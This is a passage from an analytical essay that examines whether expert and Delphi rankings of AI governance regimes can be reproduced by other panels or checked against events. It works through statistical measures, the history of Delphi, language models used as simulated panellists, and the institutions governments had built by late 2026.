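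2. They build a computer model that estimates the result of an option in any given future.
3. They run every option through hundreds or thousands of futures, which combine the uncertainties in different ways.
4. They search the results for the conditions in which each option fails. These conditions become the scenarios.
5. They redesign the options to repair the failures and run the model again.

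Analysts usually look for an option that performs acceptably in as many futures as possible, rather than the one that performs best in the most likely future. They often measure this by regret or by a minimum standard. Where the minimum is set can change which option ranks first. In the invented example, if the minimum is 4 points, C passes in all four futures, and A and B pass in three. If it is 5, A and B still pass in three, but C passes in only two.

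The method also lets people postpone arguing about probabilities. People who would never agree on the exact chance of a slow, rivalrous future may agree that it is well above or well below 29%, the point at which A overtakes B, and that is enough to choose between the two.

The fifth step is often the most valuable, because a plan that can change may beat any fixed one. Suppose a government starts with regime A, switches to B if progress turns out to be fast, and loses 2 points to the disruption of switching. This plan would score 8, 6, 8 and 4 in the four futures. Its average is 6.5, its worst case is 4 and its largest regret is 2, so it does at least as well as all three fixed regimes by every rule. This assumes that officials notice the acceleration in time and that regime A allows the switch.

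Water planners can model a reservoir because they know how much it holds and have decades of records of the river. A model of AI governance would have to estimate how a treaty changes the behaviour of rival laboratories, or how often inspectors miss a hidden training run. Nobody has records of either, so analysts would have to rely on expert guesses. Running the model ten thousand times would let them explore the consequences of those guesses thoroughly and see which ones affect how the regimes rank, but it wouldn't correct a guess that is wrong in every run.

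## Whether another panel would produce the same order

Experts would supply the guesses in such a model, and other experts might guess differently. Another panel might likewise rank regimes, policies or risks differently. Reliability is the degree to which repeating a study gives the same result, and people can repeat a study in several ways that test different things.

The easiest way to check a ranking is for someone outside the team to recalculate it from the original answers. This catches slips such as the rounding that gave the TransInstitution 51% instead of 50.3%. To make this possible, the organisers have to publish every participant's answers, without names, and the rules for combining them.

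Organisers can also put the same questions to the same people a few weeks later. Someone who rates a UN agency High in March and Low in April, without having heard a new argument, probably had no settled view. The gap should be long enough for people to forget what they wrote, but not so long that changes in AI may have given them good reason to change their minds. Usually only the organisers can run this test, because only they know who gave which answers. Readers need to see both sets of answers matched person by person.

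To test whether the order depends on the panel, a team has to give the same questionnaire to a new panel. It needs the exact wording, any background material, the recruitment rules and the feedback that the first panel saw. Nobody appears to have repeated any of the AI governance studies in the table this way.

| Study | What it put in order | Published material | What a reader can recalculate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
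| Saeri and colleagues | 24 risks | Public data archive, definitions, rating scales, recruitment rules | Averages, and how they vary between experts |
| The Millennium Project | Five regimes | Number of people who chose each label, and comments | Shares and means, but not how many people preferred one regime to another |
| Hadzovic and colleagues | Options for national policy | Group averages of the comparisons, and the researchers' own ratings of the options | Weights, consistency and totals |
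| OECD | Policy priorities | A list of ten without scores, in the web summary | Nothing |

Saeri and colleagues come closest to giving a second team the information it would need to recruit another panel. Experts needed at least two years in a relevant job or at least three substantive research contributions. The organisers invited 826 people from their own database or on participants' recommendations, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. Other experts volunteered through a public form or came through professional networks. Many panellists are co-authors of the paper, so a second team could avoid inviting them.

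The archive could also help check a weakness in the design. The experts rated only risks they knew about, so each risk effectively had its own panel. Dangerous capabilities may rank above false information partly because specialists in dangerous capabilities are more pessimistic in general. Comparing the two risks only among experts who rated both would show whether this is so.

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reuses the panel's ratings of how vulnerable different industries are. It compares them with how much attention each industry gets in 684 federal documents, and finds that finance and healthcare get relatively little. But it takes the ratings as given, and three of the researchers belonged to the original team, so it isn't an independent check.

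### Agreement within one panel

Organisers often report how far their panellists agree. If everyone has ranked the same options, the usual measure is Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1. It is 1 if all the panellists give the same order. In this invented case, three experts rank five regimes:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Expert 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
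| Expert 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Rank sum | 4 | 6 | 8 | 13 | 14 |

If there are no ties, the formula is:

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

Here m is the number of experts, n is the number of regimes, and S measures how far apart the rank sums are. The average rank sum is 9, so S is 5² + 3² + 1² + 4² + 5² = 76. W is then 12 × 76 / (9 × 120), or about 0.84.

This W is high, but small panels get fairly high values by chance. The average W for random rankings is 1 divided by the number of people, which is 0.33 for three people and 0.05 for 21. The 21 people who ranked five priorities for Ojanen and colleagues had a W of only about 0.006, so they agreed even less than random rankings usually do.

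A high W doesn't show that a second panel would agree with the first. Suppose the three experts are engineers, and three diplomats then rank the regimes, each reversing a different engineer's ranking. The diplomats' W is also 0.84, but W for all six people together is 0 because every regime has the same rank sum, 18. An organiser can raise W by recruiting people who trained in the same place or read the same things.

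The order can be stable even when W is low. If 200 people rank five regimes with a W of 0.05, two people's rankings will, on average, barely agree. But random rankings by 200 people would give an average W of only 0.005, so some regimes really are more popular than others. A second random sample of 200 from the same population would probably put much the same regimes at the top and bottom.

Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for rankings, but they tested more directly how much their results might change if the study were repeated. They used a bootstrap, in which a computer creates thousands of imaginary panels by drawing from the real answers, using some people's more than once and leaving others out, and records how much the average changes. Under business as usual, the 95% interval for the chance of catastrophe was 17% to 26% for dangerous capabilities, 15% to 28% for weapons and cyberattacks,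 12% to 25% for centralisation of power, and 12% to 22% for competitive dynamics. These intervals overlap so much that a similar panel could easily put the four risks in another order. The bootstrap can't show what people outside the organisers' networks would say, because every imaginary panel is drawn from the same people.

### The dispute over Delphi's reliability

Delphi researchers have argued about repetition since the 1970s. In *Delphi Assessment*, written for RAND, where the method originated, Sackman (1974) concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated in principle, and probably in practice. He judged it by the American Psychological Association's standards for tests, which call for evidence that scores stay stable when a test is repeated. He found no Delphi study that anyone had repeated later with an independent panel.

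Some evidence came from panels that worked at the same time. In McLoughlin's 1969 study, two groups of experts separately forecast the dates of 55 developments. For events expected before 1990, the differences between the groups' median dates had a standard deviation of about 3.5 years. A supporter of Delphi called this highly consistent. Sackman replied that it meant a margin of seven years either way, which is a lot for events expected within 20 years.

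Seven years is about right for the gap between two panels' forecasts, but Sackman treated it as one panel's margin of error. If both panels were equally imprecise, that margin would be only about five years. Either way, a new panel would probably keep the order of two events forecast 15 years apart, but could easily swap two events forecast a year apart.

*The Delphi Technique and Educational Planning* (OBrien, 1978) describes the replies to Sackman. Olaf Helmer, who had helped to invent Delphi, called the critique a "singularly vituperative attack" based mostly on misconceptions, but he conceded that many other criticisms of Delphi were justified and that it needed more research. A journal gave a whole issue to responses, and Twiss objected that Sackman's conclusions lacked empirical support. Both sides had a point, since without repeated studies neither critics nor users of Delphi can claim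 to know whether panels would agree.

Several researchers have put the same questions to different kinds of people. OBrien collected these comparisons to find out whether experts answer differently from everyone else, but they also show whether the answers depend on who is on the panel.

| Researchers | Panels | Subject | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bedford | 26 specialists; 25 housewives | Communication services in the home | Remarkably few differences |
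| Rescher, repeated by Welty | 58 senior scientists and science administrators; 192 engineering students; 43 sociology students | Effect of technology on American values | No significant differences |
| Burks | Sociologists; other adults | Future of the family | No significant differences |
| Snell | Experts; non-experts | Goals of education | Almost identical goals |
| Reisman and colleagues | Research staff, members involved in the services and lay leaders of a Jewish community federation | Relative value of the federation's services | Surprisingly high correlation |

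This is the best evidence that a different panel can produce the same order. Reisman's study is the most relevant to governance because its participants compared the value of options rather than forecasting dates.

But "no significant difference" is a weak result when panels are small. On a yes-or-no question, panels of 26 and 25 would have to differ by about 27 percentage points for a standard test to detect the difference. The first and last of The Millennium Project's five regimes were only about 9 points apart.

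The agreement also makes it harder to present a Delphi ranking as expert knowledge. If students answer like senior scientists, both may be repeating what they have read in the newspapers. In that case, a new panel from the same country would give a similar order, but a panel that grew up reading different newspapers might not.

Nutt's study of health planning was the exception. Expert groups produced better plans than consumer groups. The consumers' plans were more innovative, but the experts found them unacceptable. These groups were writing plans rather than rating a finished list. For AI governance, this suggests that who draws up the list of regimes may affect the result more than who rates it.

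Laboratory studies of Delphi are a poor substitute for repeating a real Delphi study. Rowe, Wright and Bolger point out in *Delphi* (1991) that experimenters have often simplified the feedback or used panellists without special knowledge. Studies with conflicting results may therefore have tested different techniques.

A 2011 study by Gnatzy, von der Gracht and colleagues found no significant difference between the final results of real-time and conventional Delphi. This is some reassurance about The Millennium Project's choice of software, but not about whether different panelists would have produced the same order.

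### Why a second panel might disagree

Organisers can largely determine the result by choosing the panel. In 1973 Paul Brodeur reported in *The New Yorker* on a Delphi study, commissioned for the US government, of how much asbestos dust workers could safely breathe. By his account, all but one of the health experts on the panel had received money or research support from some part of the asbestos industry. The exception, Irving Selikoff, asked why anyone was guessing about the effects when studies of workers' deaths had already shown them. Even if the panel agreed perfectly, an equally expert panel without those ties could have chosen a much lower limit.

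Drop-out can change a panel after the organisers have chosen it. In Bedford's study, the people who left had been considerably more critical of the project than those who stayed. Suppose 24 of 40 panellists (60%) favour a regime. If eight critics and two supporters leave before the last round, support rises to 22 of 30 (73%), though nobody has changed their mind. Saeri and colleagues lost 58 of their experts during their study. Comparing the first answers of those who left and those who stayed would show whether the departures mattered.

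Panellists who stay in a study tend to move closer together. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, reported that opinions usually converged strongly from round to round in RAND's experiments. Fred Woudenberg reviewed the quantitative studies in 1991 and concluded that convergence came mainly from the pressure to conform that panellists feel when they see the group's figures. He found no evidence that it came from panellists learning from each other's reasons.

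Around 1970, Cyphert and Gant tested whether false feedback would change the ratings of a panel setting goals for a school of education. They told the panel that it had rated one item highly, although the item had scored near the bottom. The item's rating then rose to above average.

Conformity makes a panel look more reliable than it is. If one panel starts with a slight preference for a UN agency and another with a slight preference for computing centres, feedback could push each towards the option it already favoured. Agreement within each panel, measured by W, would rise, but the two panels' orders would be no more alike. Sackman therefore wanted reliability figures for first-round answers, which people give before they see anyone else's. A real-time Delphi has no first round, so its organisers would have to save everyone's first answer separately.

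Even the same panel may produce another order if the question changes. Saeri and colleagues asked experts to rate the severity of risks they knew about, and asked all respondents to choose the three that concerned them most. Excessive reliance on AI ranked 20th for severity but eighth for concern. Either the wording or the wider group answering the second question could explain the difference.

Saeri and colleagues' question about harm to AI systems themselves failed more obviously. The scale described harm to people and institutions, so the experts had to adapt it, and they did so differently. Saeri and colleagues discovered the problem by reading the experts' explanations, because an average doesn't show whether people misunderstood the question. They left that risk out of their charts and warned readers not to treat its low rating as a judgement that it is unimportant.

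Some parts of an order are probably easier to reproduce than others. The panel also rated how vulnerable different groups are to each risk, and experts reached consensus on 81% of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". If ratings of regimes follow the same pattern, a second panel is more likely to agree with the first about the best and worst regimes than about those in the middle.

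### Language models as panellists

Researchers have begun asking language models the questions they would ask a panel. *Evaluating the Societal Impact of AI* (2025), from the University of Novi Sad in Serbia, compares 38 people with four AI platforms (ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and DedaAI). Both groups used AHP's pairwise comparisons to weigh six challenges AI poses for society.

| Challenge, in the order listed | Rank among people | Rank among AI platforms |
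| --- | --- | --- |
| Data privacy and security | 1 | 1 |
| Economic disruption | 4 | 2 |
| Ethical and moral considerations | 2 | 3 |
| Resource and infrastructure limitations | 6 | 4 |
| Social and cultural resistance | 5 | 5 |
| Regulation and governance | 3 | 6 |

The paper suggests that AI systems may judge issues differently from people, and that governance has to allow for this. But the platforms' combined order is exactly the order in which the paper lists the challenges. A random order would match the list only once in 720 times. The platforms may have ranked challenges higher because they came earlier in the list. The list might also reflect ChatGPT's priorities, because the researcher had consulted ChatGPT when drawing it up. Repeating the questions with the list shuffled would be easy and would help to separate these explanations.

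The platforms' answers were also more consistent than people's, with an average consistency ratio of 0.06 against 0.09. *Evaluating the Societal Impact of AI* treats consistency as a sign of competence, but the most consistent person scored a perfect 0.000 by entering a 1 in every cell, on the grounds that all six challenges mattered equally. A model that gave each item less weight than the one before it would also score well.

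A model's answer is easier to trust when readers can check it against a document. For the project that supplied the data to Hung and colleagues, researchers first compared several models with expert reviewers on six governance documents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, so they used it to classify more than 1,000 documents by how thoroughly each one covers 24 risks and 14 sectors. Six documents make a small test, but anyone who doubts a classification can read the document, whereas nobody can look up whether a UN agency would work better than supervised computing centres.

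Even for classification, a raw rate of agreement can be misleading. Suppose a typical law covers five of the 24 risks. Two raters who each marked five at random would agree on about two-thirds of the 24. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If the raters agree on 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.67) / (1 − 0.67), or about 0.70.

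Some researchers have replaced the whole panel with language models. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), the models play both the experts and the mediator who summarises their arguments between rounds. The experts differ in their personas, descriptions of the person the model should imitate. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes a panel of 50 virtual experts, all copies of GPT-4o-mini, with 40 roles such as "Economist - Macroeconomics".

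A model that imitates an economist and then a lawyer draws on the same training data for both. If those data contain a mistaken belief about how treaties work, both sets of answers may repeat it. Models from different companies may also share the mistake, because they are trained on much of the same public text. That text may include the study that researchers want to repeat. The Millennium Project's ranking has been online since 2024, so a model that puts the TransInstitution first may be repeating a result from its training data.

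The cost of shared mistakes can be calculated. If k panellists make errors of similar size, and r is the correlation between any two panellists' errors, their average is as precise as that of this many independent people:

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, 50 simulated experts are about as informative as two independent ones, and so are 1,000. *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (2025) notes that researchers disagree about whether larger panels are more reliable. Under the formula, extra members help only as far as their errors are independent, so the answer seems to depend on the panel. Even with a correlation of just 0.1, 50 human futurists from one network would be only as informative as eight or nine independent ones.

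*The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) compares how a newly convened panel of senior sleep experts and Google's Gemini answered a Delphi questionnaire on insomnia. Gemini reasoned from the evidence but didn't reproduce the experts' practical judgement or experience with patients. The gap could well be larger in AI governance, because treaties aren't tested in clinical trials and a model would have less evidence to reason from.

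Simulated panels may still help before a survey. An organiser could run a questionnaire hundreds of times, varying the order of the regimes or the definition of "effective", and rewrite any question whose answers change substantially. People may not have trouble with the same questions, so this can't replace a trial with a few real participants.

### Reporting guidelines

Health researchers have written most of the guidelines for reporting Delphi studies. The best known are CREDES, from 2017, which grew out of palliative care, and ACCORD, a checklist from 2024 for consensus methods in general. Broadly, they ask organisers to report:

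- why they chose this method
- how they selected the panellists, and how many answered in each round
- the questions, the background material and the feedback between rounds
- what would count as consensus, preferably fixed in advance
- when and why they stopped
- the results, including how answers changed between rounds
- who paid, and any conflicts of interest

Saeri and colleagues report most of this. They defined consensus on vulnerability and responsibility as at least 90% of answers within one point of the median and more than 60% exactly on it. They also disclose that the Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, though not its analysis. Ojanen and colleagues give their invitations, response numbers and consensus thresholds. By these standards, The Millennium Project's report mainly lacks a count of the people who came back or changed a rating.

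An organiser with enough participants could also repeat the ranking within a single study by randomly assigning people to two panels, letting each panel see only its own members' comments, and publishing both orders. The Millennium Project had at least 179 raters for every regime, so it could have run two panels of about 90. Any places that differed between the two orders would be too uncertain to rely on. The rest would have stayed the same despite chance and different early comments, but could still change if the organiser invited different people.

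## Whether a ranking can be checked against events

Two panels can agree on an order and both be wrong. Their agreement shows reliability, whereas validity is the degree to which a ranking measures what it is meant to measure, in this case how well each regime would work. Validity is hard to check against events because the world will probably try at most one global regime at a time. If governments set up a UN agency in 2028, nobody will observe how supervised computing centres would have done in the same years.

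Even after governments adopt a regime, events will provide little evidence of whether it works if its aim is to prevent something rare. Suppose an official thinks a regime is equally likely to halve the chance of a catastrophe within five years, from 20% to 10%, or to do nothing. The probability of five years without a catastrophe is 90% if the regime works and 80% if it does nothing, so five such years should raise her confidence that it works from 50% to only about 53%. A catastrophe, the outcome the regime is meant to prevent, would be stronger evidence and should lower her confidence to 33%.

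Comparing countries helps only a little. The EU, China and the United States govern AI differently at the same time, but each chose its rules for reasons that may also affect its safety. Harm also crosses borders, so an accident in Europe caused by a model from California would be weak evidence about whether European rules are better than American ones.

### Claims that events can settle

The claim that computing centres would work better than a UN agency combines several smaller claims, and some of these can be tested:

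- **Adoption:** by a given date, either enough states have ratified the founding treaty or they haven't.
- **Compliance:** member states either file their reports and admit inspectors or refuse. Secret violations are harder to count.
- **Detection:** a government could hide training runs in its own data centres and see how many the inspectors find. This test doesn't even require a treaty.

A detection trial would have to be fairly large. If inspectors found nine of ten hidden runs, their true success rate could still be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. A state that wanted to cheat would also try harder to hide its runs than colleagues taking part in a test.

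A trial can't show that the regime was the best of the five, but it can show that a panel rated its enforceability too highly, for example if inspectors find only two in ten hidden training runs.

A claim needs a date and a clear threshold to be checked against events. In 2024 the European policy Delphi asked how likely the EU's AI Office was to become a "powerful enforcement agency" within five years. This sets a date but no clear threshold, so people may still disagree in 2029 about whether the office is powerful. Asking whether it would fine at least three companies by then would have left little room for disagreement.

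The ratings of the five regimes in the Millennium Project's report on its 2023 survey have no dates or probabilities, so no event could contradict a rating of "High". The report contains a few claims with dates, but none is about a regime. One participant put the chance of a "singularity event" within six years at 90%, and according to the summary, many experts thought AGI could exist in three to five years.

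### The record of expert judgement

The ranking can't be scored, so the best available check is how well similar methods and people have done on questions with known answers.

Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments on Delphi in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999). Delphi panels were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, less accurate in one and about equal in two. Compared with a plain average of judgments from people who had never interacted, the panels were more accurate in twelve cases, less accurate in two and tied in two. They found no consistent advantage over other structured methods. This is decent evidence for running a Delphi instead of holding a meeting. But most of the experiments used short-term forecasts or factual questions, so the results don't show that a Delphi panel can judge an institution that has never existed.

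Philip Tetlock's evidence on political experts is more discouraging. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he scored about 28,000 forecasts by 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. As a group, they barely did better than chance and did worse than simple rules such as assuming that recent trends would continue. Specialists were hardly more accurate than well-informed outsiders. About 15% of the events they had called impossible or nearly so happened anyway.

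Tetlock later co-led the Good Judgment Project, which found volunteers who forecast world events well year after year. He called them superforecasters. Training, teamwork and frequent feedback all improved accuracy. However, most of the questions had answers within a year, while a regime for AGI might take ten years to set up and longer to judge, so nobody who ranks regimes gets such frequent feedback.

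### Weighting experts by their answers

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to use such feedback within a single study. In most panels every member counts equally. In Cooke's method, they earn their weight:

1. The analyst collects ten or more "seed" questions from the panel's field. The analyst knows the answers, or will before the study ends, but the experts don't.
2. For each question, each expert gives a median and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time.
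3. The analyst scores calibration, meaning how well the ranges match reality, and informativeness, meaning how narrow they are.
4. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight. Experts with very poor calibration get a weight of zero.
5. The analyst applies these weights to the experts' answers to the questions of real interest.

An expert whose 90% ranges contain only four of ten answers is almost certainly overconfident. If each range really had a 90% chance of containing the answer, a result this poor would occur about once in 7,000 attempts.

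Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the method on 33 professional studies in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017). They calculated weights from 80% of each study's seed questions and scored the weighted panel on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. The advantage came from narrower ranges, since calibration was somewhat worse than with equal weights.

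A panel on AI governance could answer seed questions about treaties and inspections, such as how many states ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in its first four years, or how long a particular inspectorate took to hire half its staff. Good answers would show that an expert knows how institutions behave and how much to trust their own knowledge. No seed question can show whether the expert can judge a regime for AI systems that may be able to deceive inspectors, because nobody yet knows the answers to questions about such regimes.

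The Millennium Project can't apply these performance weights to its 2023 ratings, because it collected labels rather than ranges. It might not want to anyway, since they would give a poorly calibrated diplomat no weight, which is hard to reconcile with the Project's case for broad participation. One compromise is to use performance weights for factual questions, such as how many states would sign, and equal weights for questions about what is acceptable.

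### Forecasts of AI progress

The Forecasting Research Institute has scored forecasts about AI itself. In its 2022 tournament, the median expert expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster in 2035. Two companies announced results at that level in July 2025. In 2026 the Institute concluded from recent benchmark results that the median expert on its newer panel was still substantially underestimating progress.

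This record has limited relevance to judgements about institutions. A benchmark has a fixed scoring rule, a new result every few months and a trend to extrapolate. For treaties, there are few past cases, and states choose whether to join while watching what their rivals do. A forecaster who is consistently wrong about mathematics scores could still be right about how China would respond to inspectors.

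Forecasts of AI progress affect how experts rate regimes. If a UN agency would take 15 years to set up, an expert who expects AGI in 2050 can reasonably rate it High, but one who expects AGI in 2030 should regard it as useless for the first AGI systems. If panellists systematically underestimate the speed of AI progress, they will overrate regimes that take a long time to set up. An organiser could correct for this by asking panellists to rate each regime twice, once assuming AGI in 2030 and once assuming AGI in 2050.

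### What a conditional forecast measures

A conditional forecast is an estimate of how likely one event is if another happens. Suppose a panel puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% if the great powers sign a treaty and at 20% if they don't. These forecasts don't by themselves show that the treaty would halve the risk.

But the panel could give these figures while believing that the treaty has no effect on the risk. In this invented example, the panel imagines 400 equally likely futures, some cooperative and some rivalrous. It puts the risk at 5% in every cooperative future and 25% in every rivalrous one, with or without a treaty.

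| | Treaty signed | No treaty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperative futures | 120, with 6 catastrophes | 60, with 3 catastrophes |
| Rivalrous futures | 40, with 10 catastrophes | 180, with 45 catastrophes |
| All futures | 160, with 16 catastrophes (10%) | 240, with 48 catastrophes (20%) |

The whole gap arises because cooperative governments are more likely to sign. News of a signature would be a good reason to worry less, but forcing reluctant governments to sign would not reduce the risk.

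The bias can also hide a treaty's benefit, because governments may sign only when they are frightened. If the risk without a treaty would be 30% in the futures that frighten them and 15% in the rest, a treaty that halved the risk would lower it to 15% in the frightening futures. The panel would then give a risk of 15% both with and without a treaty.

An organiser can reduce the problem by describing the world just before the decision. For example, the organiser could ask panellists to assume that relations between the powers are exactly as they are today, and that the US Senate either approves or rejects the treaty by one vote. These two futures differ in little besides the treaty, so the gap between the forecasts is closer to the treaty's effect. Without such an instruction, a panel that estimated the risks in Saeri and colleagues' list under several regimes would have the same problem.

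Forecasters have already answered questions of this kind about AI policy. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology to estimate the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if language models could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. With safeguards on the models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, the median fell back to 0.4%. This estimate covers two specific policies rather than a regime, but a useful comparison of regimes could take the same form.

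Such forecasts remain difficult to check. If governments sign the treaty, the 20% forecast can't be tested, because it applied only if they didn't. What happens next is a single event, which isn't enough to tell a well-judged forecast of 10% from a careless one of 30%.

Simulated worlds avoid this limit because organisers can run them again. In its FOCUS programme, the American intelligence research agency IARPA had forecasters answer what-if questions about simulated worlds, including games of *Civilization V*. A panel could rank sets of rules for a simulated arms race, and the organisers could then run the simulation under each set. This would test how well the panel judges what would have happened. It would test the ranking of real regimes only as far as the simulation resembled the real world.

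### What governments had built by late 2026

By November 2026, three years after The Millennium Project's survey opened, its five regimes could at least be compared with what governments had set up. The UN had a scientific panel and a forum but no agency. The General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 with 40 experts. The panel publishes assessments but neither sets nor enforces rules (The Next Web, 2026). The forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, was scheduled to meet first in Geneva in July 2026 and again in New York in May 2027, according to the web page for the panel's *Preliminary Report*.

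| Regime rated in 2023, by rank | What existed by late November 2026 | What was missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. TransInstitution with narrow AIs | Summits that governments, companies and civil society attend | A permanent body, and narrow AIs that check licences |
| 2. Multi-agency model led by a UN AGI Agency | UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | The agency |
| 3. Decentralised emergence of AGI | Many developers, some of which release their models | An AGI without an owner |
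| 4. Supervised computing centres | National controls on chip exports | International supervision and equal access |
| 5. UN AI Agency with two divisions | UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | The agency and both divisions |

No government or group of governments had adopted any of the five proposals, so the 2023 order can't be compared even with the order of adoption. The treaty in the 2023 survey would have given all its members equal access to the computing centres. If anything, policy has moved the other way. The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips, although it has licensed some sales, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

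The same survey's ratings of separate rules allow a slightly better comparison with events. Of those who rated each idea, 57% gave 9 or 10 out of 10 to requiring compliance with a UN convention on AGI, and 38% gave those scores to connecting a UN agency to an independent monitoring system like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. By late 2026 the UN had a panel somewhat like the climate one, though it doesn't monitor licences, and there was no convention on AGI. This shows that the scores are a poor guide to what comes first, but it isn't a failed forecast, because the raters had judged what a regime should include rather than what governments would do.

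### Institutions that nobody rated

The most substantial new intergovernmental organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), wasn't on the 2023 list. China proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai a year later (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). None of them belonged to the G7 or the EU (The Business Times, *Waico*). By November it had 38 founding members, and China was the first to approve the agreement (EconoTimes, *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*, 2026). WAICO is meant to focus on practical partnerships and building capacity in poorer countries, so it comes closest to the models for distributing access in Maas and Villalobos's review.

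*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) compares WAICO with 14 other bodies and agreements, giving each one point for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. WAICO scored 1 out of 5, joint last, and the EU's AI Act scored 5. Guey and colleagues wrote before the signing, so WAICO would probably score higher now. The score counts the parts an institution has, not how well they work, and they decline to predict what WAICO will achieve, "which no one can yet know".

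Other governments chose different routes:

- **European Union:** under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, the European Commission could from August 2026 demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and fine the developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.
- **United States:** in September 2026, President Trump brought together technology executives who signed an agreement based mainly on self-regulation, as The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* describes it. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It has no legal force.
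- **United States and China:** the two countries agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that it would include a channel for warning each other about serious incidents and an exchange of methods for testing models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

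Bessent also said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA notes that no written statement after the talks included this. Without a text, a violation is hard to define, so even compliance can't be tested properly.

### Feasible is not the same as effective

These developments are evidence about feasibility. Outside the EU, governments mostly created bodies and agreements that publish reports, hold talks, share skills or rely on goodwill. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a UN committee approved a draft that would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI. The draft passed by only 79 votes to 57, and the United States and the EU objected. A UN agency that certifies licences will be harder to set up, since even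 a role in convening discussions is this controversial. Trump has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

The UN's leadership is proceeding cautiously. At a summit in Barbados that month, Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to create a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. The summit wasn't meant to adopt a treaty or binding rules, according to Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi”*. The UN's technology envoy said there that rich countries have about 500 teams for responding to AI incidents and low-income countries have six. A global regime that depends on national inspectors and response teams would therefore have very little capacity in much of the world.

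Three years is a short time to test a ranking, though. The IAEA began work in 1957, more than three years after President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in December 1953. WAICO took only a year from proposal to signature, but it requires little of its members.

The adoption of a regime doesn't show that it would work best. Governments find it easiest to adopt a regime that constrains nobody, so easily adopted regimes may tend to be weak. The White House agreement took effect quickly because companies could join without accepting legal duties. Most of the European panel had rejected continued reliance on self-regulation, and Washington's adoption of it doesn't prove them wrong. Similarly, if governments never adopt the computing centres, that wouldn't prove the centres couldn't have controlled AGI.

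Evidence of effectiveness is scarce even for existing arrangements. According to UN News (2026), the UN's scientific panel counted more than 40 governance frameworks and sets of ethical guidelines, and found that people rarely test whether they work. The panel also said that governments need evidence before they act, but that by the time it is clear, acting may be too late. Rankings are meant to help governments decide before the evidence is clear, so waiting for events to confirm them would defeat their purpose.

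### Rankings meant to inform debate

A defender of these studies can reply that, like a policy Delphi, they are meant to inform debate, not to predict anything. On this view, they shouldn't be judged by whether the TransInstitution would work best.

That is a fair reply to someone who treats the 51% as a forecast. But "this ranking informs debate" is also a factual claim, and it is much easier to test than the ranking. An organiser could recruit officials who work on technology policy and divide them at random into three groups:

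1. The first group reads the five proposals and the panel's comments, in random order and without any ratings.
2. The second reads the same material with the ranking by top-two share, in which the computing centres come fourth.
3. The third reads it with the ranking by mean score, in which they come last.

Everyone then explains the strongest objection to each regime, says which regimes could be combined, estimates how far the panel agreed, and chooses one regime for further study. If the ranking informs people, the second and third groups should give better explanations than the first. If they choose the top-ranked regime more often but understand it no better, the ranking persuades them without informing them. A difference between the second and third groups would be a particular problem, because both rankings come from the same answers. Detecting a rise from 50% to 65% in the share who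 explain an objection correctly would take about 170 people per group.

The Millennium Project also claims that its study influenced policy, through the UN expert panel that Glenn chaired. In an essay, Glenn (2026) listed four items for the General Assembly to consider: an observatory to track progress towards AGI, a certification system, a framework convention, and a feasibility study for a UN AGI agency. The convention and certification resemble rules that the 2023 panel rated. The TransInstitution, which ranked first among the regimes, isn't one of the four.

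A historian could test this claim by finding out when each item first appeared in Glenn's drafts and asking the Council why it chose him. Items he had proposed before the survey can't be results of it. Some doubt would remain about what the Council would have done without the study.

A ranking is harder to check if it influences governments. If officials set up a TransInstitution because it ranked first, its adoption would be a result of the ranking, not independent evidence that the panel had judged its prospects well. An organiser who wants to test a panel's forecasts of adoption should therefore collect them separately, keep them sealed until the deadline, and publish only the arguments in the meantime.
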